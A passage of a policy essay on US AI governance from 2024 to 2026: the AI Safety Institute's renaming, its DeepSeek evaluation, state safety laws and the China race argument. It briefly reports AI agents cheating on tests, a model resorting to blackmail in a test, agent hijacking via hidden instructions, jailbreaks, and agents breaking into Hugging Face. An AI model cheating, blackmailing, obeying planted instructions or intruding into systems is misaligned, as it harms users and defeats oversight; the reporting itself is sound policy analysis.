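The testing was much narrower. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. That autumn the institute's staff and their British counterparts tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 for skill in biology, hacking and software development. They published the results, including unflattering ones. Publicly known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards), for example, succeeded in most of the institute's attempts on the Claude model. Neither test covered fairness.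 The companies took part voluntarily, and the institute had no power to delay a release.

Officials made a mild version of the competition argument from the beginning. Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, argued that safety builds trust, trust speeds adoption, and adoption leads to more innovation. The turn towards national security also began before Trump returned to office. In October 2024 Biden signed a memorandum on AI and national security that made the institute the government's main contact for companies willing to have their models tested.

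### What changed in June 2025

On June 3, 2025, Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The word "safety" appears in the statement only as part of the office's old name.

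| Area of work | Institute, 2023 to early 2025 | Centre, from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber, biological and chemical risks | Tested models for cyber and biological risks, and led a federal taskforce that also covered chemical ones | Kept, as examples of "demonstrable risks" |
| Access to companies' models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements |
| Guidance for developers | Safety, security and misuse | Security |
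| Fairness and discrimination | Part of the consortium's work | Not listed |
| Identifying AI-made content | Part of the mandate | Not listed |
| Chinese and other rival models | No separate task | Assess their capabilities, their spread, and any backdoors or foreign influence |
| The race itself | No separate task | Assess "the state of international AI competition" |
| Other governments | Helped found a network of safety institutes to share testing methods | Oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology and secure American dominance of standards |

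The tests that safety advocates cared about most survived. The word "demonstrable" could still have excluded a lot of work, because in mid-2025 it was much easier to show that a model could help a hacker than that one might escape its developer's control. In practice, the staff have had enough freedom to publish research on how AI agents cheat on tests, a mild version of the behaviour that alignment researchers fear. The office has its own reason to study cheating, because cheating makes its measurements of models' abilities unreliable.

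NIST had started to drop fairness from its agenda before the institute was renamed. In March 2025 WIRED reported that NIST had sent the consortium's members a new agreement that did not mention "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness". NIST instead asked them to work on reducing "ideological bias", and one working group was to develop tools to expand America's global position in AI. The agency continued some work on wider harms elsewhere. NIST (2026) describes a programme in its Information Technology Laboratory that helps organisations assess the positive and negative effects of the AI systems they use.

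Two outside readings of the change appeared quickly. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, saw a pivot from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and competitiveness. Americans for Responsible Innovation, the group that later backed the chip bills, instead welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name", in a statement by MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The continuity is real if the core mission was testing models for dangerous abilities. Carvao's reading fits the centre's stated purposes better. By March 2026 it had five focus areas:

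- the spread of AI through the American economy
- foreign conditions that favour American AI
- strategic competition with China
- the secure use of American AI
- the protection of American AI from adversaries

A serious accident caused by an American model would fall under the fourth of these at best.

International work changed less than the centre's new mandate to resist foreign regulation would suggest. The centre kept working with the British institute, and the network of safety institutes still publishes shared advice on testing, although it too has dropped "safety" from its name.

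### The DeepSeek evaluation

The centre released its best-known publication on September 30, 2025. Its staff compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, some public and some built with universities and other agencies. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises the results.

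| What the staff measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Software engineering and hacking tasks | The best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model |
| Cost | One American model cost 35% less on average for similar performance on 13 benchmarks |
| Agent hijacking | Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions |
| Jailbreaking | DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for American models |
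| Political content | DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives |
| Popularity | Downloads of DeepSeek models had risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025 |

The hijacking test is safety work. In a hijacking attack, someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email, and the agent obeys them instead of its user. In the centre's simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. A business choosing a model for its agents needs to know how vulnerable it is to such attacks, whichever country it comes from. The institute had published its first experiments on hijacking in January 2025, before anyone asked it to assess Chinese models.

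The jailbreaking result, which Anthropic later cited in its May 2026 paper, matters mostly to people who use DeepSeek through someone else's service. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, a report on another Chinese model, acknowledges that people who run an open model themselves can get round its safeguards anyway. This also applies to gpt-oss, whose weights OpenAI had released.

The cost comparison, by contrast, helps buyers but does not make anyone safer. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the cheaper American model as GPT-5-mini. Whether the hacking results are good or bad depends on the purpose of the test. The summary treats DeepSeek's weaker performance as a shortcoming, but someone worried about misuse would welcome a freely downloadable model that is worse at hacking.

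The political test used 190 questions about Chinese history and politics, according to i-HLS, a security news site. It is reasonable to worry about chatbots that repeat state propaganda. But the White House requested this test in the same document in which it told NIST to delete "misinformation" from its guidance on AI risk, so it was dropping false information as a general concern while still testing for it when it came from Beijing.

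The evaluation was both safety work and competition work. Most of its measurements were ones a safety institute would make. Its competitive purpose showed in the choice of subject and in the announcement, where Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

There is little sign that staff skewed the results to suit him. They later found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 might resist hijacking and jailbreaking better than other Chinese open models they had tested. NIST also reported that Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese model, agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. In NIST's evaluation of DeepSeek V4, staff first reproduced one of the developer's own scores to rule out mistakes in their set-up, then estimated the American lead at roughly eight months.

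All these published reports are about Chinese models. The centre's agreements with American companies let staff test models before release, and even waive the terms of service that normally forbid jailbreaking, but the results go back to the companies in confidence. Since the renaming, the public has mostly read about the weak safeguards of Chinese models, though in 2024 it could read about those of an American one. By publishing an estimate of the gap between the two countries with each new model, the government also keeps the premise of a race in circulation, however carefully staff calculate the gap.

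### Safety items in the Action Plan

The instruction to test Chinese models for propaganda came from the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published on July 23, 2025, with "Winning the Race" on its cover. Its opening pages state the race premise in the form that David Sacks, one of its signatories, preferred: "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards". The White House concluded from this that American companies "must be unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape". The plan praises Trump's repeal of Biden's order on AI. It also calls for a review of the Federal Trade Commission's Biden-era investigations and for less federal AI money for states with burdensome rules.

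Many safety advocates were nonetheless pleased with the plan. It has sections on evaluations, biosecurity and AI incidents, and another on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control and robustness. In *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) welcomed policies that would reduce risk "while maintaining America's lead in innovation".

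The White House begins the interpretability section of its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025, AGORA copy) by admitting that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood". It argues that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. That is a good reason to fund research, but not a reason to wait for the results before building a more powerful model, as Pachocki's proposal for pausing at thresholds would require. Safety research kept its place in the plan because it could help the United States use AI, but the plan did not include a slower pace as an option.

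The plan could direct agencies to act, but only Congress could give them new money. The table shows how far the main items had progressed, based mostly on NIST's March 2026 progress report and later notices.

| Item in the plan | What had followed by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Interpretability, control and robustness | A research programme under DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was the main proposal. NIST, a partner in it, did not list it among its activities in March |
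| Better methods for evaluating AI | Draft guidelines on automated tests, and a separate draft on measuring how much AI helps people do dangerous things, open for comment until February 2027 |
| National security tests of frontier models | More voluntary agreements with companies, but no duty to take part |
| Tests of Chinese models | Several published reports |
| Security standards for AI data centres | NIST was still planning a workshop and a study of gaps in March |
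| Response to AI incidents | Suggested practices for companies to follow during training and testing |
| Biosecurity | Testing for biological risks continued. The plan's other main proposal, on screening DNA orders, depended on different agencies |
| Removal of misinformation, diversity and climate change from NIST's risk framework | Still listed as future work in March |

The completed items are mostly ones NIST could do by itself with existing staff, such as reports and draft advice. This is true of both competition and safety items, so the slow progress on data-centre security is only weak evidence that anyone was neglecting safety on purpose. Even deleting politically unwelcome topics, which required little more than editing, was unfinished eight months later.

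These items produced no binding rule on developers. Soon after the plan appeared, the law firm Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan* predicted at least some new regulation that would treat safety problems as national security matters. The prediction proved partly right in June 2026, when Anthropic faced new regulation, but that regulation had nothing to do with the tests in the plan.

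The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security saw a different risk, that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would do plenty of testing of the wrong kind. Its *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* urged CAISI to choose first which biological disasters it most needed to prevent, then design tests for the AI abilities that could cause them. That advice is more pressing because CAISI's budget is small.

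### Who wanted to keep the institute

The campaign to save the institute began before Trump won the 2024 election. That October, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Information Technology Industry Council, which would be on opposite sides of the chip bills two years later, organised a letter asking Congress to put the institute into law. The more than 60 companies, universities and non-profits that signed it pointed out that other countries were setting up similar bodies, and linked the institute's work to American innovation and leadership.

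After the election, the arguments relied even more on rivalry. In its comments for the Action Plan, ARI (2025) warned that terrorists could use frontier models and that "hostile regimes" would try harder to steal them from American labs. Anthropic asked the government to preserve the institute and expand its ability to test American and foreign models for threats to national security, citing DeepSeek as an example. OpenAI suggested that a reimagined institute might oversee companies that volunteered for federal testing in return for relief from state laws.

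Three months later, assessing foreign models was one of the centre's official tasks. Anthropic may have helped bring this about, but DeepSeek's success had alarmed so many officials that they could easily have thought of it themselves.

Competition framing is less likely to have caused the losses. Trump had promised during the campaign to repeal Biden's AI order, and his party objected to work on discrimination and misinformation across government. Lutnick himself cited censorship and regulation. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) treated the change as a further sign of the new administration's preference for innovation. A Republican administration would probably have cut these subjects even if it had not believed in a race with China.

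Britain's institute changed in a similar way without a change of government. In February 2025 the Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said that it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. At the time, British ministers were talking about crime and national security and said little about beating China. They may have been trying to please Washington, so the two cases aren't fully independent. Still, the British case suggests that a turn towards security can lead such an institute to drop work on fairness even when nobody is promising to win a race. The British institute did not take on opposing foreign regulation, which seems to be a specifically American addition.

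The evidence therefore fits a limited version of narrowing. The change of president explains most of what the office lost, while its new tasks come mostly from rivalry with China. Studying a Chinese model's prices or politics leaves the office's small staff less time for the next American model.

It is harder to judge whether the argument about competition with China saved the office. The argument gave Republican officials a reason to keep something their predecessors had built, and they kept it while dropping Biden's reporting rules. But the largest AI companies also wanted the office to survive. A voluntary federal tester gives them expert help with security and access to government knowledge about weapons, and places little burden on them. Their influence might have been enough to save it without that argument.

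### Powers and money in late 2026

The centre's access to AI models has improved. In 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release, and renegotiated its earlier agreements to match Lutnick's instructions, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It also leads the federal taskforce on AI and national security, founded in 2024, whose members include the National Security Agency and the energy and homeland security departments. It received about 400 responses when it asked for advice on securing AI agents.

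Its leadership has been much less stable. In April 2026 the government hired Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as director and removed him within days. Officials forced him out because he had worked at Anthropic, which the administration was then fighting, according to Washington Post sources cited in *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026). His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, took over as acting director, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026).

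The centre also played little visible part in the year's biggest confrontation over a model's safety. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which led the company to withdraw them. The department lifted the restrictions by the end of the month, after Lutnick said he was satisfied with the company's safety plans. The government's strongest power over a frontier model came from a law about foreigners' access to American technology, and the centre, which tests such models, still had no legal power over them. In July the White House set up Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate the repair of software flaws, and did not name the centre among the agencies involved.

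In September Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reports. The centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The task list in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is almost word for word the one from June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

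The public now sees less of the centre's work, which may be a more important change. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems performed, although it still issues guidance. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics quoted in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) fear the administration could soften findings to protect the industry. Others think being closer to Trump could bring the centre more attention and money.

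The centre needs the money. Congress gave it up to $10 million for 2026, the same as the institute's initial budget in 2024 and about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. In July 2026 the government pledged $5 billion for the use of AI in scientific research (Kovac 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). That is 500 times the centre's budget, though a one-off pledge and an annual budget are not strictly comparable. Officials who believe that American AI must be secure to win could have funded the centre generously on those grounds, but so far they haven't.

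The office was a gain for safety advocates and, as one would expect from Pierson's work, it has outlasted the president who created it, two name changes and at least three directors. Its purpose was easier to change, because the Commerce Department could rewrite it with a press release.

An act of Congress would make that harder. In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to establish the centre in law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called that sum insufficient, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He proposed $100 million, which would have put the centre's funding slightly ahead of the British institute's, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also proposed, then withdrew, lifting a cap on the number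 of technical experts the centre could hire. The bill would also give the office a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

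## The race argument in fights over AI safety laws

One reason the House science committee could approve Obernolte's bill unanimously is that it imposes no duties on AI companies. When legislators have tried to impose such duties, opponents have cited the race with China as a reason to vote no.

### California's SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill about AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored it. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* explains that the bill would have required developers to reduce the risk of catastrophes such as a biological attack, and barred them from releasing a model that still posed an unreasonable risk. Developers would also have needed an outside auditor and a way to shut the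 model down. The state senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May, according to Fortune (2024).

Technology investors were publicly attacking the bill by June, and three letters from August set out the industry's case. NVCA (2024), the trade association for venture capital, predicted that the bill would "undermine America's global leadership in AI". The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote that Chinese companies were "rapidly catching up" and that this was therefore the worst time to burden American ones. OpenAI (2024) argued that federal rules would do more than state rules to preserve the American advantage over "countries like China".

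China was a small part of the case. Andreessen Horowitz listed seven main objections, including perjury penalties and unfairness to open models, and none was about China. The firm did warn that developers might leave for other states and countries, including China. But China is an unlikely place to escape regulation. It has required security assessments for public generative AI services since 2023, and Abiri cites a finding that they delayed Baidu's chatbot by roughly six months.

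OpenAI had a cleverer argument. It agreed that AI might help people make biological or nuclear weapons, called this a matter of national security, and concluded that federal bodies such as the AI Safety Institute should handle it instead of California. The institute could test models only if their developers agreed. A year earlier, Dario Amodei had warned the Senate of "extraordinarily grave threats" to national security from AI. Safety advocates had wanted officials to see the danger that way, and OpenAI used the same description to argue against state action. This is the clearest example in the campaign of security language helping an opponent, though OpenAI was appealing to the fear of weapons, not the race with China.

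Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised any provision of his bill, as Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reports. His office's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024) names supporters of the bill with security credentials, including Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre, and Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defence.

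The legislature passed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. He objected that it covered models based on size and cost, and so might miss small but dangerous ones. He pointed out that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but he didn't mention China. He may have had reasons he didn't give, but concern about jobs in California seems a more likely one than rivalry with China.

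### The attempts to override state laws

In May 2025 the House narrowly passed a tax and spending bill that would have frozen state regulation of AI for ten years. According to PBS, supporters said a patchwork of state laws was hurting American companies' ability to compete with China. Ted Cruz, who led the effort in the Senate, said the way to win was to out-innovate China, not to "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

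Legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors opposed the freeze, according to Inside Privacy. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, worried about children online and about musicians whose voices AI can copy. She negotiated a compromise with Cruz that would have cut the freeze to five years and, according to CFO Dive, exempted some kinds of law. The deal collapsed, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze.

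The 99-1 margin exaggerates the defeat, because Cruz voted to remove the freeze after his compromise failed. He blamed several groups that had "hated the moratorium", including China, Newsom and the leader of a teachers' union, according to Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1*. He did not mention the Republican governors. Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington research group, told StateScoop that America could not win a global race if it burdened its companies with conflicting state rules.

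Senators had heard that argument for weeks. It lost mostly to concerns about children's safety, musicians' rights and the states' wish to govern themselves. Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who sponsored the winning amendment with Blackburn, spoke first about robocalls and deepfakes. She then added that the vote left room for a federal framework that "accelerates U.S. leadership", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's statement *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Amodei also opposed the moratorium, in a New York Times essay that began with a test in which his company's model resorted to blackmail.

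After another attempt in Congress failed that autumn, Trump issued an executive order on December 11, 2025. In it, he said the country was racing its adversaries for supremacy in AI and that excessive state regulation was an obstacle. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states with burdensome ones. He also asked for a bill that would override state laws but exempt those that protect children, which had had the most popular defence in July. He asked for no such exemption for laws about catastrophic risk.

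A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, and New York's governor signed an AI safety law the following week. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), six members of Congress from both parties released a 269-page draft in June 2026 that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call reports that the draft came days after Trump set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, and that a safety group objected that it did too little about advanced AI. By December, none of the three main frontier AI proposals in Congress would override stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

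Companies also took the argument into elections. Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, were among the first donors to Leading the Future, a political group that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had sponsored the state's safety law and was running for Congress. The group's leaders said his law would make it possible for China to win the race. But its advertisements attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, whose software immigration agents use. The group seems to have judged that Democratic voters in Manhattan cared more about immigration raids than about competition with China.

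In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group, Public First Action. One of its founders, Brad Carson, also heads Americans for Responsible Innovation. The group supports AI safeguards as well as chip controls to keep America's lead. Donors on both sides were therefore funding groups that accepted the premise of a race with China. Hashim and colleagues expect spending on AI in the 2028 elections to far exceed spending in the 2026 midterms.

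### Did safety advocates help their opponents?

Opponents of regulation mostly do not seem to have taken the race argument from safety advocates. Technology companies had been citing competition with China to argue against regulation since at least 2018, before most safety advocates took up the argument. In their letters against SB 1047, Andreessen Horowitz cited a New York Times article to support its claim that China was catching up, and OpenAI cited an essay by its own chief executive and letters from members of Congress. Neither quoted a safety advocate on the race. When opponents have quoted safety advocates, they have usually done so to mock them. In October 2025, for example, David Sacks accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" after one of its founders published an essay about his fear of AI.

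It is easier to argue that safety advocates left the premise of a race without a prominent opponent. In the 2023 testimony that Abiri quotes, Amodei also said that stopping American development would "hand over its power" to adversaries with different values. In March 2025 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all sent the White House advice on its AI plan. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google described a global competition. Anthropic, the most safety-minded of the three, agreed with the other two about the contest. It supported the aim of strengthening American dominance and asked the government to remove barriers to rapid deployment.

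Despite that agreement, Anthropic opposed the freeze on state laws and supported California's next safety bill. The agreement may have made it look as though both sides accepted the premise, but the companies fighting those laws would have invoked China anyway, and the officials they were addressing already believed in the race.

### Would safety rules lose the race?

Some safety advocates accept that there is a race with China but reply that their rules cost too little to affect it. The blogger Scott Alexander argued this in late 2025 in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten.

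1. The United States has about ten times as much computing power for AI as China, which is worth a lead of one to two years.
2. The leading state bills ask large developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test for dangerous abilities and report what they find. Two non-profits that already do such testing, METR and Apollo Research, spend perhaps $5 million and $15 million a year. If a company spent $25 million, that would be a thousandth of a $25 billion training run.
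3. People at AI companies told Alexander that delay and complexity would raise the true cost to about 1 percent. He added another 1 percent for measures advocates might request next, such as outside audits.
4. With training 2 percent more expensive, a tenfold advantage becomes about 9.8.

By contrast, Alexander cited estimates that selling China advanced chips could cut the US advantage to about twofold. He found it suspicious that Sacks and others cited the race when opposing safety rules but favoured those sales.

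His tenfold figure is reasonable, if a little high. Parrack put the ratio at about nine to one, and Epoch AI's 2025 estimates imply five to one. The exact ratio barely affects the conclusion, since a 2 percent reduction would still leave 4.9 of a fivefold advantage. The cost of training matters more. Testing that costs $25 million adds 0.1 percent to the cost of a $25 billion training run, but 2.5 percent to the cost of a $1 billion run. Even if rules made training 10 percent more expensive, the tenfold advantage would only fall to about nine.

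Rohit Krishnan agreed with many of Alexander's points but thought Alexander had measured the wrong thing. In Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, Krishnan argues that compliance slows everyone who has to deal with it. Facebook's legal department is about 2.5 percent of its staff, he says, but it strains the business by far more than that. He adds that regulations tend to accumulate, as they did in aviation after the September 11 attacks, and that China's apparent lack of interest in superintelligence could change quickly. To show how much is uncertain, he took five questions, such as how hard alignment is, gave each four possible answers, and had Claude assign odds to the 1,024 combinations, though he didn't claim the odds were accurate.

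Krishnan's point about delay is the important one, and Alexander's figures help show why. If a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years, then losing 2 percent of it sets developers back three to six days. A law that made them wait 30 days for permission to release a model would set them back five to ten times as long, even if the testing cost very little. So Alexander is probably right about laws that require disclosure, but Krishnan has reason to worry about laws that require approval. They disagree less than the titles of their essays suggest, since Krishnan also thinks that testing and whistleblower protection can be useful and that most current proposals don't yet do serious harm.

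Alexander answered the worry about accumulating rules by arguing that small rules now could prevent a panic later. His argument gets some support from June 2026, when the Commerce Department had no law designed for dangerous models and so used export controls on Anthropic's models. But any advocate who wins by showing that a rule costs only 2 percent has accepted that rules should be judged by their effect on the race, and will have to redo the calculation for the next rule.

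Others claim that safety would speed America up. *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (Klaassen and McDonald, 2026) argues that the winner is whichever country puts AI to use throughout its economy, and that people won't use what they don't trust. It cites a 2025 survey in which 72 percent of people in China said they trusted AI, against 32 percent in the United States. It recommends independent evaluations, attempts to break systems before release, and help for workers.

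Their own account of the survey weakens the argument. They attribute China's trust largely to decades of technology visibly improving people's lives and to the state's promotion of it. Neither is a result of independent safety testing. Better safeguards might still reassure Americans, but the comparison with China isn't evidence that they would. The argument is also weaker for rules on AI the public never sees. A patient may care whether anyone has tested a hospital's AI, but will never see a model that a lab uses only to build its successor, the kind many safety advocates fear most.

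### Abiri's three assumptions

Abiri goes further, arguing that deregulation doesn't even protect national security. He disputes three assumptions and has the most data on one of them, that a lead in AI will last. The gap between the best American and Chinese models on MMLU, a widely used exam for AI, shrank from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. On a mathematics test, it fell from 24.3 points to 1.6.

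These figures overstate how far China had caught up. By the end of 2024, the best models from both countries scored near the maximum on MMLU, so the test could no longer distinguish between them. Government testers later estimated an American lead of about eight months. A lead of that size can last for years if the follower keeps following, but it would shrink if the leader slowed down alone. Abiri has a stronger case in arguing that a burst of speed won't create a lead that rivals can't close. The exception is again AI that improves itself.

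Abiri next disputes the assumption that oversight slows companies down enough to matter. He points out that British financial firms in a supervised testing scheme won authorisation 40 percent faster than usual. At the US Food and Drug Administration, the median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. Both examples compare slower regulators with faster ones, so they don't show that a company moves as fast with a regulator as without one. The drug example does suggest that a well-funded office works faster, but the federal AI testing centre is not well funded.

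Sacks wrote in January 2025 that Biden's AI order had "hamstrung" American companies without anyone asking whether China would do the same, and added "Obviously not." But China already had binding rules on generative AI. Baidu waited six months for approval, nearly as long as the whole American lead, so a badly run approval process could clearly matter in a race. Abiri accepts that poor regulation can be costly, and cites American banking rules that raised the industry's expenses by more than $50 billion a year.

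Abiri's most useful argument for safety advocates is his case against the remaining assumption, that racing without safeguards makes a country safer on balance. He expects more cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term, easier access to biological weapons after that, and eventually AI that nobody controls. Each would damage the winner of the race as well as the loser. A hawk can accept this argument without giving up any belief about China, and an advocate who has spent years defending chip controls as a way to stay ahead can still make it. The incidents of 2026 also made the argument easier to believe. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an American company's AI attacked another company based in America, and China was not involved.

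### Laws won on other grounds

In September 2025, California passed SB 53, a replacement for SB 1047. Wiener wrote it after a group of experts appointed by Newsom recommended more transparency. It requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. Wiener dropped SB 1047's ban on releasing unreasonably risky models and its requirement that developers build in a way to shut models down. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul insisted on changes to the RAISE Act that brought it close to California's law.

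Wiener and Bores pointed mainly to the danger of catastrophe and to promises the companies had already made. Hochul added that the federal government was failing to act. Both laws were weaker than the bills Wiener and Bores had started with, so arguing from harm did not get them everything they wanted. But the laws have survived an attempt to override them and a presidential order against them, and they don't depend on any official's view of China.

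The reasons sponsors in Congress gave for AI safety bills shifted during 2026. When Jay Obernolte announced the FRONTIER Act in July, he promised both to protect Americans from catastrophic risk and to keep the United States "the global leader in AI", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill's text, published by the Office of Rep. Trahan as *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, and the definition does not mention any rival.

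Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, argued almost entirely from events when they introduced a bill to require a reliable way to shut down AI models. In their announcement, from the Office of Rep. Lieu, they cite the attack on Hugging Face and the hacking abilities of Anthropic's models. George Whitesides presented a bill to monitor AI that improves itself as a response to lab employees' statement on pacing AI, which had more than 1,300 signatures by then, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides.

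| Measure | Main duty on developers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Publish safety plans and report serious incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours | Signed in December 2025, in force from January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | Publish safety plans, accept outside audits, report incidents | Revised in November, not law |
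| MONITOR Act | Get approval before releasing an advanced model | Introduced, not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Admit government evaluators, meet safety standards, keep to any limits on pace | Discussion draft |

The SAFE AI Act is the strongest evidence against the claim that the race argument narrowed the policies lawmakers will consider. It would let the government limit how fast a company's models gain abilities, a measure that belief in a race ought to rule out. One of its three sponsors, Celeste Maloy, is a Republican. The sponsors put the word "safety" in the headline of their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), seventeen months after Lutnick removed it from the federal testing centre's name. In September Bernie Sanders had gone further, with a bill to ban superintelligence permanently (Barrett,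 *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026).

The SAFE AI Act is still only a bill, and one Republican's support does not give it a majority. Most of it would take effect only after 18 months. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus and a president still opposed to regulation. Still, in December the White House gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. Officials who had resisted such demands for years acted within months of AI agents breaking into real systems, and nobody had to persuade them that auditors would help beat China.

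Adam Schiff has used both kinds of argument. In July he and Jim Banks, the Republican behind the chip bills, introduced a measure to help companies resist distillation by "foreign adversaries" (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026). A few months later he proposed the MONITOR Act, which would require American companies to get permission before releasing their best models. Working with a hawk on one bill evidently did not stop him from proposing strict rules at home.

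A draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and many safety advocates also criticised it. Ordinary business interest could explain the draft without the race premise. The dispute shows that a safety-minded company and the wider safety movement can want different laws.

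### What voters say about speed and safety

Polls suggest that the public needs little persuading to support AI safety rules. In spring 2025, Gallup asked about 3,100 American adults whether they preferred keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, or developing AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9 percent chose speed. Gallup's partner in the survey was the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen America's position against China, so sponsor bias toward this answer seems unlikely. However, the question combined AI safety with data security, which is popular for its own reasons.

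The wording of a poll question can reverse the result. In July 2024 the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, told about 1,000 Californians that SB 1047 would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophes if they had not taken precautions. Fifty-nine percent supported the bill and 20 percent opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce told its respondents that the bill would create a new agency and could cost small startups tens of millions of dollars in fines. Twenty-eight percent supported it and 46 percent opposed it. Lieu's announcement cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86 percent of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown. It is worth checking what those voters were told before quoting the figure.

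The institute tested the race argument more directly in June 2024, again with about 1,000 people. Three quarters of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible so that America would be first to get extremely powerful AI. But the careful option included keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so some respondents may have chosen it to be tough on America's enemies.

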